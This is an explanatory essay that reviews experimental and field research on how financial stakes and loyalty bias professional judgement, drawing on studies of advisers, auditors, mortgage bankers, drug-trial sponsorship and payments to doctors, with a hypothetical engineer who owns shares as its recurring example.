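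These debaters seem to have believed what they said, but this may have come from how they prepared rather than from deceiving themselves to feel or sound better. People who prepare one side of a case think of more arguments for it, and the debaters came up with nearly one more for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. The debaters apparently didn't account for having searched only for arguments on their own side. Moore and colleagues expect the same of an auditor who has argued that a client should keep her firm, because her own arguments will come to mind when she judges the client's accounts.

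*Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (Zhang and Rand, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. One group earns money for persuading other people to support or oppose a cause, while a second group earns it for summarising the arguments on one side. The first group's opinions should shift further if wanting to persuade distorts belief, and the two groups should shift about equally if one-sided preparation is enough. The title of Zhang and Rand's 2025 paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, favours the second explanation.

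The belief is just as wrong under either explanation, but the remedies differ. An engineer who has spent a month preparing the case for releasing a product may have talked herself into it, even if she owns no shares in the company. Selling any shares she did own would not help with that, but having a colleague who had not prepared the case judge the product might.

### Advisers on commission

Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen applied the before-and-after test to financial advice in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Participants acting as advisers recommended one of two investments, A or B, to a client. They earned a $1 commission for recommending A. Some learned about the commission before they looked at the investments, and others learned about it only after they had looked and formed a view.

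With the first pair of investments, more than 60% of the advisers who knew about the commission from the start recommended A, compared with 33% of those who learned about it late. With a second pair, the figures were 53% and 25%. All the advisers knew about the one-dollar commission when they made their recommendation, and it was worth the same to all of them, so greed alone can't explain why it influenced one group so much more than the other.

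Perhaps advisers in the first group avoided thinking about the client and took the money. To find out, the team ran further experiments online and also asked the advisers what they believed. In one with 900 participants, the order of information changed the share who thought the client would prefer A by about 34 percentage points. The team offered no reward for accuracy in this experiment, so an adviser could have given this answer just to justify her recommendation.

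The advisers' choices for themselves are harder to explain as lying. An adviser who knows that A is worse can still sell it to a client, but she has no reason to want it herself. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, where Saccardo works, the researchers asked participants to pick an investment for themselves at the end of each experiment, and the participants still picked A, even though it was worse. Some may have wanted to look consistent, but they would have had to accept a worse investment to do so.

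Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche found something similar in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, which they summarised on a University of Oxford law blog (2016). Their advisers chose among three investments, the riskiest of which they had designed to appeal to very few people. Among 99 participants, a commission for recommending the riskiest investment raised the share who later bought it for themselves by about 17 percentage points, even though their own earnings then depended on the choice. Chen and Gesche also found signs that a commission may keep distorting advice after it ends. This would suggest that advisers had come to believe in the product, since a liar should become honest once lying stops paying.

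### Choosing what to learn first

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when people learned of their stake. At work, people often have some say in this. An engineer can ask what a release would mean for her shares before she opens the test results, or put off thinking about it. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) gave 8,923 people acting as advisers a similar choice in a series of online experiments.

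The advisers again recommended one of two products. Product A gave the client a 60% chance of winning $2. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80% chance of winning $2, or a bad version, with a 40% chance. Each adviser saw the result of one random draw from B. By Bayes' rule, a winning draw raises the chance that B is the good version from one half to two thirds, which makes B worth $1.33 on average, against $1.20 for A. A losing draw lowers the chance to one quarter and B's value to $1.00. The adviser also earned 15 cents for recommending one particular product, whether or not it was the better one. Recommending that product against the evidence cost the client an average of 13 cents after a winning draw and 20 cents after a losing one.

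Saccardo and Serra-Garcia began by assigning the order in which advisers learned about their commission and saw the evidence. As expected, when the commission and the evidence pointed to different products, advisers who saw the evidence first gave better advice. When both pointed to the same product, the order made no difference. If order mattered only because people pay less attention to whatever they learn second, it should have changed the advice in both cases.

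The researchers then let the advisers choose whether to see the evidence or their commission first. When the choice was free, 55% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law chose the evidence, as did 45% of a general sample. Some of these may have been indifferent, so the researchers put a price on the choice. About 30% of advisers gave up money to see the evidence first, and 41% did so to see their commission first.

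A liar has no reason to pay to learn about her commission a moment earlier, because she will recommend whatever pays more in any case. Paying makes sense only for someone who wants the commission but would find it awkward to take once she had seen clearly that the other product was better. The people who paid for the opposite order seem to have recognised the same temptation in themselves and tried to guard against it. They also behaved more ethically in a separate task, and more of them chose never to learn about their commission at all.

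The researchers granted each adviser's request to see the commission or the evidence first with a probability of 75%, so they could compare advisers who wanted the same order but did not all get it. When the commission conflicted with the evidence, advisers who asked for and saw the commission first recommended the product that paid it about 20 percentage points more often than those who asked for and saw the evidence first. There was no such gap among advisers who got the opposite of the order they wanted. If the gap arose only because some advisers were more dishonest than others, the dishonest ones would have recommended the product that paid the commission in either order.

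The advisers' beliefs changed along with their advice. When the draw from B was unwelcome, their estimates of B's quality stayed closer to the starting point of one half, as if they had partly ignored the draw. But advisers who had asked to see the commission first, and did, also reacted less to welcome draws. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found only weak evidence that seeing the commission first made advisers discount unwelcome draws more than welcome ones.

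These results bear on an old philosophical puzzle about self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description that most writers can accept: some motive or emotion leads a person to hold a false belief despite the evidence, and her behaviour may suggest that she is partly aware of the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether she can do this intentionally. If she sets out to fool herself, it seems that she must know what she is doing, and that knowledge should prevent her from being fooled. Yet the advisers who paid to see their commission first, and did see it first, gave more self-serving advice than those who wanted this order and did not get it. They could have misled themselves without planning to believe something false, just by arranging to see the unwelcome evidence when they were least inclined to take it seriously.

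So the before-and-after test separates liars from sincere believers too sharply. An engineer who checks her share price before every safety review may give each verdict honestly and still be partly to blame for her errors. Other people can also anticipate the problem. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let third parties choose the order for the advisers, the third parties whose pay depended on the client's winnings were more likely to show the advisers the evidence first.

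When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia reduced what advisers could gain from a distorted belief, only 13% still asked to see the commission first. But when they raised the gain above its original level, the share who asked did not rise to match. They suggest that people feel less torn when the reward is large enough, so they have less need to fool themselves before taking it. If they are right, conscious lying may be more common, relative to self-deception, when the stakes are largest.

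### When the better option is obvious

Gneezy and his colleagues also tried a third pair of investments, in which B was so clearly better that nobody could make a reasonable case for A. This time, about 30% of advisers recommended A whether they learned of the commission early or late. Saccardo explained that removing every justification had "eliminated any scope for self-deception".

The three pairs together give a rough idea of how much distortion is sincere. In the first two, learning of the commission early raised the share who recommended A by about 27 and 28 percentage points, which is about half of all recommendations of A in the groups who knew early. The other half came from people who would have recommended A in either order, because they honestly preferred it or wanted the dollar. Honest preference can't explain much of the 30% who recommended A in the third experiment, where it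 was obviously worse, though a few people may have answered carelessly. If a similar share of advisers in the first two experiments would have recommended any option for a dollar, deliberate and sincere distortion were about equally common. If more of them honestly preferred A, sincere distortion was more common.

This estimate comes from one research team's work with small sums, and it counts an adviser as sincere even if she only avoided forming an opinion. The proportions could be quite different for a professional with a career at stake. But the effect of ambiguity is consistent with Kunda's claim that people need a justification for what they want to believe. An engineer can misread an unclear test result in good faith, but when the danger is obvious she must either report it or lie about it.

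The more clearly the evidence pointed to danger when a product was approved, the stronger an investigator's case that the engineer who approved it knew it was dangerous. If the evidence was ambiguous, the approval is much weaker evidence that she was dishonest. She could hand over all her notes and answer every question truthfully, and still have misjudged the danger because of her shares.

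## Whether people can correct for their own stake

An engineer who suspects that her shares are affecting her view of a product could try to correct for it in two ways. She could ignore the shares and look at the test results again as a stranger would, which helps only if she can drop a point of view when she wants to. Or she could raise her first estimate of the danger by as much as she thinks the shares have lowered it, which helps only if she knows roughly how large the distortion is. Moore and colleagues tested both abilities and found little sign of either.

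### Auditors and their clients

The first experiment tested 139 auditors who worked for one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sporting goods chain sold memberships lasting one year, three years or a lifetime, and counted all the fees as income for the current year. The auditors said whether they would accept the company's figures and what they thought the right figures were. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were advising a potential investor in the company.

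The company's auditors accepted its accounts 29% of the time and the investor's advisers 21% of the time, a difference of about one case in twelve. When the auditors worked out their own figures, those hired by the company again came out slightly more favourable to it, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference, of .081. The test statistic printed beside it implies about .046, just under the usual cut-off of .05, but the reported averages fit the larger number better.)

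The effect was small, but the auditors had little reason to favour anyone, because the client was imaginary and they never had to meet it or defend their answers to it. They also had reasons to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Nine asked the researchers afterwards to leave their answers out. Both groups were judging whether the accounts followed the rules, which doesn't depend on who is paying, so an investor's adviser should be no stricter than a company's auditor.

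This experiment can't show whether the auditors could have been impartial if they had tried, or whether thinking about the fee or thinking about the client swayed them. Real auditors have both a fee and a client, so Moore and colleagues separated the two in the laboratory.

### Paying people to be impartial

The researchers recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. All four read the same report on a company that settled disputes online. The buyer and seller each estimated the company's value, the agents advised them on these estimates, and the buyer and seller then bargained over the price.

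Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to make it as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent who came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. (The $17.6 million comes from the paper's table and main analysis, but a later sentence puts these agents $2.9 million above the professors, which implies $16.9 million.) An agent who had only been pretending for her client's sake had every reason to stop at this point, because a slanted figure could no longer help the client and might lose her the bonus.

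Moore and colleagues concede that some agents may have repeated their earlier advice without believing it, in order to look consistent. But only the experimenter would have noticed an inconsistency. A professional who has publicly defended a client's figures has much more to lose by contradicting herself, so the pressure to look consistent is probably stronger at work than it was in the laboratory.

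### Money against loyalty

The agents were paid in one of three ways. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a commission, which was 50 cents for each million dollars of the price if they represented the seller, or for each million dollars below $30 million if they represented the buyer. The rest received $3 and could earn up to $10 more if their client chose to give them future business.

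The form of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations, although Moore and colleagues had predicted that agents with more to gain would be more biased. Even agents on a flat fee, whose pay did not depend on the price, gave valuations that favoured their client.

Pay did affect what the agents told their clients. About half of those on a flat fee or a commission endorsed the client's valuation without reservation, compared with 17% of those hoping for future business. The rest of that last group suggested changes, two thirds of which would have made the price even more favourable to the client.

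In a follow-up experiment, researchers paid another 56 agents a flat $9 each and varied how well they knew their clients. Some agents spent a few minutes talking with their clients about their home towns and hobbies, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and some never met them. The sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million and the buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients erred in the client's favour by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but this difference could have been due to chance.

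The evidence is too thin to conclude that loyalty distorts judgement and money doesn't. The first of these experiments divided 56 agents between two sides and three pay schemes, which left only about nine in each combination, and their valuations varied widely. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that one pay scheme would have had to widen the gap between the two sides by about $8.5 million more than another to reach statistical significance, when the whole gap was only $7.8 million. The financial incentives were also trivial, since an agent on commission who moved the price by $4 million earned an extra $2.

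Every agent also had a client, so the experiment could show whether money had any effect beyond that of loyalty, but not the effect of money alone. Mayraz's farmers and bakers had no client, and their predictions were still biased towards the prices that would earn them more.

The experiments better support a narrower conclusion, that a role can bias someone who has no financial stake. An engineer who sold all her shares but still thought of the product as her team's would be in much the same position as the agents who were paid a flat fee.

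Moore and colleagues suggest why loyalty might affect beliefs more than money does. People are uncomfortable when they notice they have said something they don't believe, and they often resolve this by changing what they believe. Someone who argued a one-sided case for a commission can tell herself she did it for the money, but if she did it for a colleague she has no such excuse, so she may find it easier to decide that the case was a good one. The experiments did not test this explanation.

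People may also find it easier to recognise the influence of money than that of friendship. In 2004 the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a case in which the defendant was the vice-president, Richard Cheney. Cheney was a long-standing friend and had recently given him a lift to Louisiana for a duck hunt. Scalia wrote that if anyone could reasonably think a justice could be "bought so cheap", the country was in deeper trouble than he had imagined. Moore and colleagues reply that he could have been influenced without knowing it. He also addressed whether he could be bought, when the more obvious worry was the friendship.

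### What people think of their own bias

The agents who valued the company knew that their role had affected them, and rated their own bias at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 10 (powerful bias). But they underestimated how much it had moved their valuations. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.9 million, but those valuations were $3.6 million above the professors'. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million, but theirs were $4.2 million below.

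If every agent had corrected her valuation by the amount of bias she admitted to, the gap between the two sides would have fallen from $7.8 million to about $6.7 million. In the follow-up experiment, where agents admitted to more bias, it would have fallen from $5.2 million to about $3.5 million. Agents could report a bias of at most $3 million in either direction, but the average answers were far below that limit.

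The agents' confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy. Each agent could bet on her private valuation. The bet raised the prize from $3 to $6 but required her valuation to be within $1.5 million of the professors'. In the follow-up, 57% took the bet and only 25% were accurate enough to win it. Agents decided whether to bet about as well as if they had tossed a coin. An engineer's certainty may therefore give her managers very little evidence about whether her shares have misled her.

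People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency that Pronin, Lin and Ross named in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to let self-interest influence one's view of the common good. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. In another class, 30 students rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85. But these students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be less afraid of public speaking. People notice when they procrastinate or feel afraid, but a biased judgement feels the same to them as an unbiased one.

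Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people recognise a bias they have just shown. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. These 79 then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, but only 24% of them accepted that they had overrated themselves. Some of the rest were presumably right, since some students really are better than average.

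Another experiment avoids that difficulty. Researchers gave 20 pairs of students a bogus test of social intelligence, then told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid than their partner did. On average, students in those pairs rated the score's influence at 4.30 out of 7 on their partner's opinion of the test and 3.57 on their own. A second question, which asked whether each opinion was "self-protective", found no significant difference between students' ratings of themselves and their partners.

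The samples were small, but the main result has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated two of the studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States (*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, 2021). Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a public record of repeated studies, lists the outcome as mixed, presumably because participants also claimed fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, which the original students had not. That difference was only about a third of a standard deviation.

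Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two reasons for the blind spot besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, and because bias mostly works outside awareness, they find nothing. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they take anyone who disagrees to be biased. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that doctors tend to think gifts from drug companies affect other doctors' judgement but not their own. In the same way, the engineer may decide that a worried colleague is the biased one.

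### Judging the rules about conflicts of interest

A stake can also influence people's views on how conflicts of interest should be handled. Sharek, Schoen and Loewenstein asked 179 physicians, 224 financial advisers and 1,430 members of the public to rate a conflict-of-interest policy for either medicine or finance. The physicians were more critical of the medical policy and the financial professionals of the financial one, while the public rated the two about equally. *What's It To Me?* (Bruton and Sacco, 2017) cites this result as evidence that professionals take on the biases of their institutions. The pattern looks like self-interest, though insiders may also see practical problems that outsiders miss.

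Bruton and Sacco's own experiment avoids this problem, because its 229 participants were undergraduates with no special knowledge of the cases. They read that their state would receive extra research funding and pass some of it on to students as tuition rebates. A university whose researchers attracted more outside money would get a larger share, leaving less for other universities in the state. The scheme was fictitious, but it gave the students a small reason to want research at their own university to continue.

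The students then judged ten cases in which a researcher had a financial interest in the work. Some students saw only cases from their own university, and others saw only cases from a competitor. Students recommended letting the researcher keep both the project and the financial tie in 44% of cases at their own university and 36% at the competitor. They recommended stopping the research in 18% of cases at their own university and 23% at the competitor.

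Yet the two groups gave similar ratings of how serious the conflict was, how unethical the situation was and how likely it was to affect the researcher's objectivity. The students apparently saw the problem equally clearly whether it was at their own university or another, but were more willing to tolerate it at their own. They were more like the engineer who knows the risk and calls it acceptable than the one who fails to see it. Bruton and Sacco attribute the difference to the rebate, but the students' attachment to their own university could also have produced it, since no group judged its own university without the prospect of a rebate.

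In the United States, universities review the financial interests that their federally funded researchers declare, so the reviewers often have a similar reason to be lenient. An engineer who wonders whether her shares are a serious enough conflict of interest to mention also has a stake in the answer.

### What a person can do alone

The simplest remedy is to resolve to be fair, but the evidence that this works is poor. The agents in the valuation experiments were told to be impartial and offered payment for succeeding, yet they still gave slanted figures. Babcock and colleagues report that in earlier work they told players in the motorcycle lawsuit about the self-serving bias. The warning changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements, because players expected the bias in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves.

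Professional codes still often rely on good intentions. In 2002 the American Medical Association's code barred physicians from ever putting their own financial interests above their patients' welfare. Moore and colleagues remark that a physician who took this seriously would work for free.

Considering the opposite, which means looking for reasons why one might be wrong, has much better support. Babcock and colleagues asked some of their players to list the weaknesses of their own case, which nearly closed the gap between the two sides' predictions. It also cut the average legal costs of a pair from $27,308 to $13,478. The instructions told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect and told defendants the reverse, so some players may just have adjusted their guesses to fit this hint. But the earlier warning about bias had achieved nothing, so most of the improvement probably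 came from writing the list.

Babcock and colleagues chose this exercise because it had already reduced other errors. In one experiment they review, people who listed arguments against their own predictions became less overconfident. In another, people who gave reasons why events might have turned out differently were less inclined to think they had known the outcome all along. These experiments did not involve a financial stake, so the evidence on stakes comes mainly from 49 pairs of business students. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true gap after the exercise could have been zero or well over $10,000.

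The players also did the exercise because a researcher told them to, and nobody else in the negotiation saw what they wrote. An engineer who feels objective has little reason to start such a list, and she may leave out the most serious item if her managers or the company's lawyers might read it. Still, the exercise takes so little effort that it is worth doing before any important verdict, even one she feels sure of.

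She could also decide what would count as safe before she sees any test results. Otherwise she may conclude that the tests the product failed are the ones that matter least. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found something similar in hiring. Participants chose between male and female applicants for jobs usually associated with one sex. They decided that the job required whatever strengths the applicant of the preferred sex had, even though they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

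That study concerned sex, not money, so it is only indirect evidence for the engineer. She also already wants the product to pass when she sets the criteria, so she might set a low standard. Writing it down early would at least prevent her from relaxing it to fit the results. Bruton and Sacco recommend the same precaution for scientists, who can publicly register a study's design before carrying it out.

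A related precaution is to look at the evidence before learning what one stands to gain, which improved advice in experiments by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia. An engineer who already owns shares can't forget them, but she can avoid checking their price before a review. The participants who chose to see the evidence first also behaved more ethically elsewhere, so those who most need the precaution may be the least likely to take it. Other researchers have registered a laboratory replication, due to finish in 2027, to test whether the findings hold under closer control.

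Finally, the engineer could ask what she would say if a rival company had produced the same test results. None of these experiments tested whether making this comparison improves people's judgement, but it plausibly could, because people notice bias more easily in others, and Bruton and Sacco's students were stricter with researchers at a competing university. A rival may also be the wrong choice. The students stood to gain if research at the other university stopped, so some of their strictness may have been self-interested. An engineer whose shares would rise if a competitor withdrew its product would also have a financial reason to be strict. She might do better to imagine the results coming from a company in an unrelated industry. The public's even-handed ratings in the study by Sharek and her colleagues offer some support for this, since most of those people had no stake in either profession.

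## Evidence from banking, medicine and technology research

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or online volunteers who stood to gain or lose a few dollars. An engineer with $600,000 in shares has more reason than any of them to want a particular answer, but she also knows her subject far better. Researchers can't assign stakes that large at random, so the evidence on them comes from records of what professionals did in their ordinary work and lives.

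### Bankers who bought houses

House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. Securitisation, in which banks bundled home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments, helped drive the boom. After the crash, a national commission of inquiry wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", and many people concluded that the bankers had seen the danger and carried on for the sake of their bonuses.

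In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used bankers' own home purchases to examine what they believed about house prices. A trader who expects a crash may still sell mortgage securities because her pay depends on it. But nobody pays her to buy a holiday flat, and if prices fall she loses her own money. Her private purchases are therefore better evidence of her beliefs about house prices than anything she says at work. Shares in her employer would be weaker evidence because people sometimes hold them out of loyalty.

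The researchers took names from the public list of people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They searched property records for 400 people who worked with mortgages, mostly vice-presidents and managing directors at banks, lenders and investment firms. They also searched property records for two groups with no special knowledge of housing. One was 400 equity analysts, who worked for similar firms but followed companies outside housebuilding. The other was 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the mortgage group by age and place of work.

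If the bankers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least stopped buying them, but they did neither. In 2005 the bankers bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between bankers and analysts was statistically significant, but the gap between bankers and lawyers was not. The gap between bankers and analysts was also wider in Southern California, where the bubble was large, than in New York, where it was milder, though the Californian comparison includes only 52 people.

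Cheng and colleagues compared what each person earned from buying and selling homes after the start of 2000 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they already owned. Trading lowered returns in all three groups. The bankers lost 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts and 1.8 points more than the lawyers, though the second difference could easily be chance. Among the bankers, those who issued mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who bought them. People at the firms whose shares later fell furthest also did worse than people at the firms that came through best. If the people closest to the bad loans had been quietly protecting themselves, they should have done better in both comparisons.

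### Other reasons to buy a house

The bankers apparently expected their high incomes to last, and so were betting that the boom would continue. The average income on their mortgage applications rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom years, compared with 16% for the analysts, so they might have bought second homes because they had become rich, even if they expected prices to fall. But if they had thought the boom was temporary, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and there was no clear sign that they did. They also resold many of their boom-time purchases in 2007 and 2008, and those who had lost their jobs seem to account for much of the selling.

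The bankers also borrowed about the same share of the price as everyone else, typically 80%, and showed no particular preference for states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting borrower for the rest of the debt. This suggests they were not planning to leave their lenders with the loss.

Some of the bankers may have hedged by betting against the shares of housebuilders. Cheng and colleagues could not rule this out because they could not see the bankers' other investments. But such bets are expensive and track house prices poorly, so most of the group probably did not rely on them.

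The study also measured views on house prices in general, not on subprime loans, the risky loans to borrowers with poor credit that many of these people packaged and sold. Their views on the two could differ. Emails disclosed in later lawsuits show that some issuers of mortgage securities called them garbage. A banker could know that a bundle of loans was bad, and lie about it, yet sincerely and wrongly believe that rising prices would rescue it, or at least that her own flat was a sound investment.

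Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly rational person with the bankers' information might have missed the bubble. That would excuse the bankers for failing to sell, but it would not explain why they bought more eagerly than the analysts.

People who are enthusiastic about property and expect prices to keep rising may be more likely to take jobs in mortgages. If so, they would buy more houses than equity analysts even if their pay had no effect on their beliefs. Daily work could have had the same effect. Many mortgage securities were priced as though a severe fall in house prices was almost impossible, and someone who works with such prices for years may come to accept that assumption without any wishful thinking. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests cannot distinguish between the possible reasons for the bankers' optimism.

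The study makes it hard to believe that most of these people knew the housing market was about to collapse and hid it. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn that changing bankers' pay may not be enough to prevent another crisis. Similarly, if an engineer happily lets her own children use a product, her managers can be fairly sure that she thinks it is safe, but she could still be wrong, as the bankers were when they acted on their own judgement.

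### Who pays for a drug trial

Medicine offers far more data, because thousands of trials have tested drugs and devices, some funded by the manufacturer and some not. The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others.

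Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They could draw almost no conclusions about whether sponsored studies play down side effects, because only four papers addressed this and their combined estimate was compatible with a large difference in either direction.

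Their search ended in February 2015, but the pattern has continued. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures are high partly because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

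Careless methods do not seem to be the reason. Cochrane's reviewers found sponsored studies no worse on most of the usual checks, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is receiving which treatment. Even if every trial is sound and nobody misreads a result, a company can build a favourable body of research by testing only drugs it already expects to succeed, comparing them with weak alternatives, or publishing the successes and leaving the failures unpublished.

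Different funders often test the same pair of drugs, which allowed Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, to separate these explanations. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, a competitor's drug. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that others funded. Since both sets of trials compared the same two drugs, neither the merits of Effexor nor the choice of a weak rival can explain the difference.

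Oostrom made this kind of comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, counting a drug as sponsored if its maker had funded the trial or had ties to the authors. On average, a drug beat the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship added 0.17, about half that amount, and raised the chance that the drug would be the best in its trial by 28 percentage points. Oostrom confirmed that companies test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, and restricting the comparison to identical pairs kept those two differences out of the estimates.

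She then looked for the cause. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair had similar doses, durations and severity of illness among patients. These features accounted for only about 4% of the effect, though the estimate is imprecise and the true share could be almost half. Publication mattered much more. Results for sponsored drugs were more likely to be published when the drug did well than when it did badly, while for other drugs the result made less difference.

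To see how much this could explain, Oostrom added the unpublished trials she had been able to find, which reduced the effect by 20%. But she had results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she had found, including them all would remove about 90% of the effect, though this is a rough calculation that depends on strong assumptions. The effect did shrink after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. This is what we would expect if unpublished failures were the main cause, but other rules on openness were also changing at the time.

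### What the authors concluded

So most of the difference between sponsored and independent trials may come from which trials get published, and little from how anyone interpreted the data. But someone has to decide not to publish a trial. That person may know the drug is weak and want to hide it, or may sincerely believe the trial was poor because the dose was too low or the patients were unusual, though they would never have looked for these faults if the trial had succeeded.

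Oostrom gives an example of how reasonable such objections can sound. An independent review had found that the herb St John's wort helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then paid for a trial that found no benefit in major depression, and its authors criticised the earlier studies for comparing the herb with inadequate doses of other drugs. Critics replied that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's supporters did not expect it to help such patients.

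Biased interpretation is easier to detect by comparing a study's conclusions with its results, because the results are already fixed when the conclusions are written. In six papers that Cochrane's reviewers combined, conclusions agreed with results about 17% less often in sponsored studies than in others. Reviews of other people's trials offer a similar test, since a reviewer has no control over what those trials found. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* reports that 40% of company-supported reviews recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the rest. That difference could have been due to chance, but the same researchers had earlier found a significant difference between reviews they had matched closely by drug and disease.

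The pattern is odder in animal research. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that these cholesterol-lowering drugs looked more effective in independent experiments than in company-sponsored ones. Perhaps companies want accurate results at this stage because they must decide whether to pay for expensive human trials. Yet despite their weaker results, 18 of the 19 sponsored papers reached a conclusion that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 independent papers, a difference just short of statistical significance.

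These comparisons come closer than other research on sponsorship to studying motivated reasoning. They rest on few studies, and they do not show whether an author believed her conclusion or wrote it to please the company.

### Payments to doctors

Drug companies also pay the doctors who choose what to prescribe. In the United States, 67% of physicians received a payment between 2015 and 2017, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties*. In *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (2020), Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues gathered 36 studies of whether such payments are associated with prescribing the company's drugs.

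HealthDay (2020) reported on 36 studies of the association between drug company payments to doctors and prescribing. In 30 of them, every analysis found a positive association, and the other six had mixed results. Paid doctors also prescribed more branded drugs and had higher prescribing costs.

A count of studies doesn't measure the size of the effect, which varies a great deal even for small gifts. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues published a study of Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Doctors who had received a single meal from a drug company, usually worth less than $20, had 18% higher odds of prescribing one promoted statin over its alternatives, and more than twice the odds of prescribing one promoted antidepressant over its alternatives.

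Companies do not choose their guests at random, so the association between payments and prescribing could simply reflect a habit of feeding doctors who already like their products. Mitchell and colleagues found that prescribing rose after the payments, and rose further when doctors received more, which counts against this explanation. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) described these patterns as signs that the payments were the cause. They are suggestive, but both could appear even if no payment changed a doctor's mind, because a good sales representative can tell which doctors are about to adopt a drug, and a company has good reason to spend most on its keenest customers.

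A meal is also an unusual stake, because the doctor keeps the benefit whatever she prescribes. A consultant who hopes for another contract does have something to gain, but for most other doctors gratitude or familiarity seems a likelier explanation than greed. That would fit the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which agents on a flat fee favoured their clients as much as agents on commission did. Or the doctor may have learned something over lunch, since the company's representative presumably talked about the drug.

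### The case for the companies

In three 2015 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and a national correspondent for the journal, argued that the medical profession had become too suspicious of industry. She pointed out that much of the evidence against financial ties was correlational and seldom showed harm to patients. Doctors and companies need each other to develop treatments, and the person who knows most about a new drug has often worked with its maker. Suspicion can also do harm if it keeps knowledgeable people from giving advice or makes good researchers ashamed of useful work.

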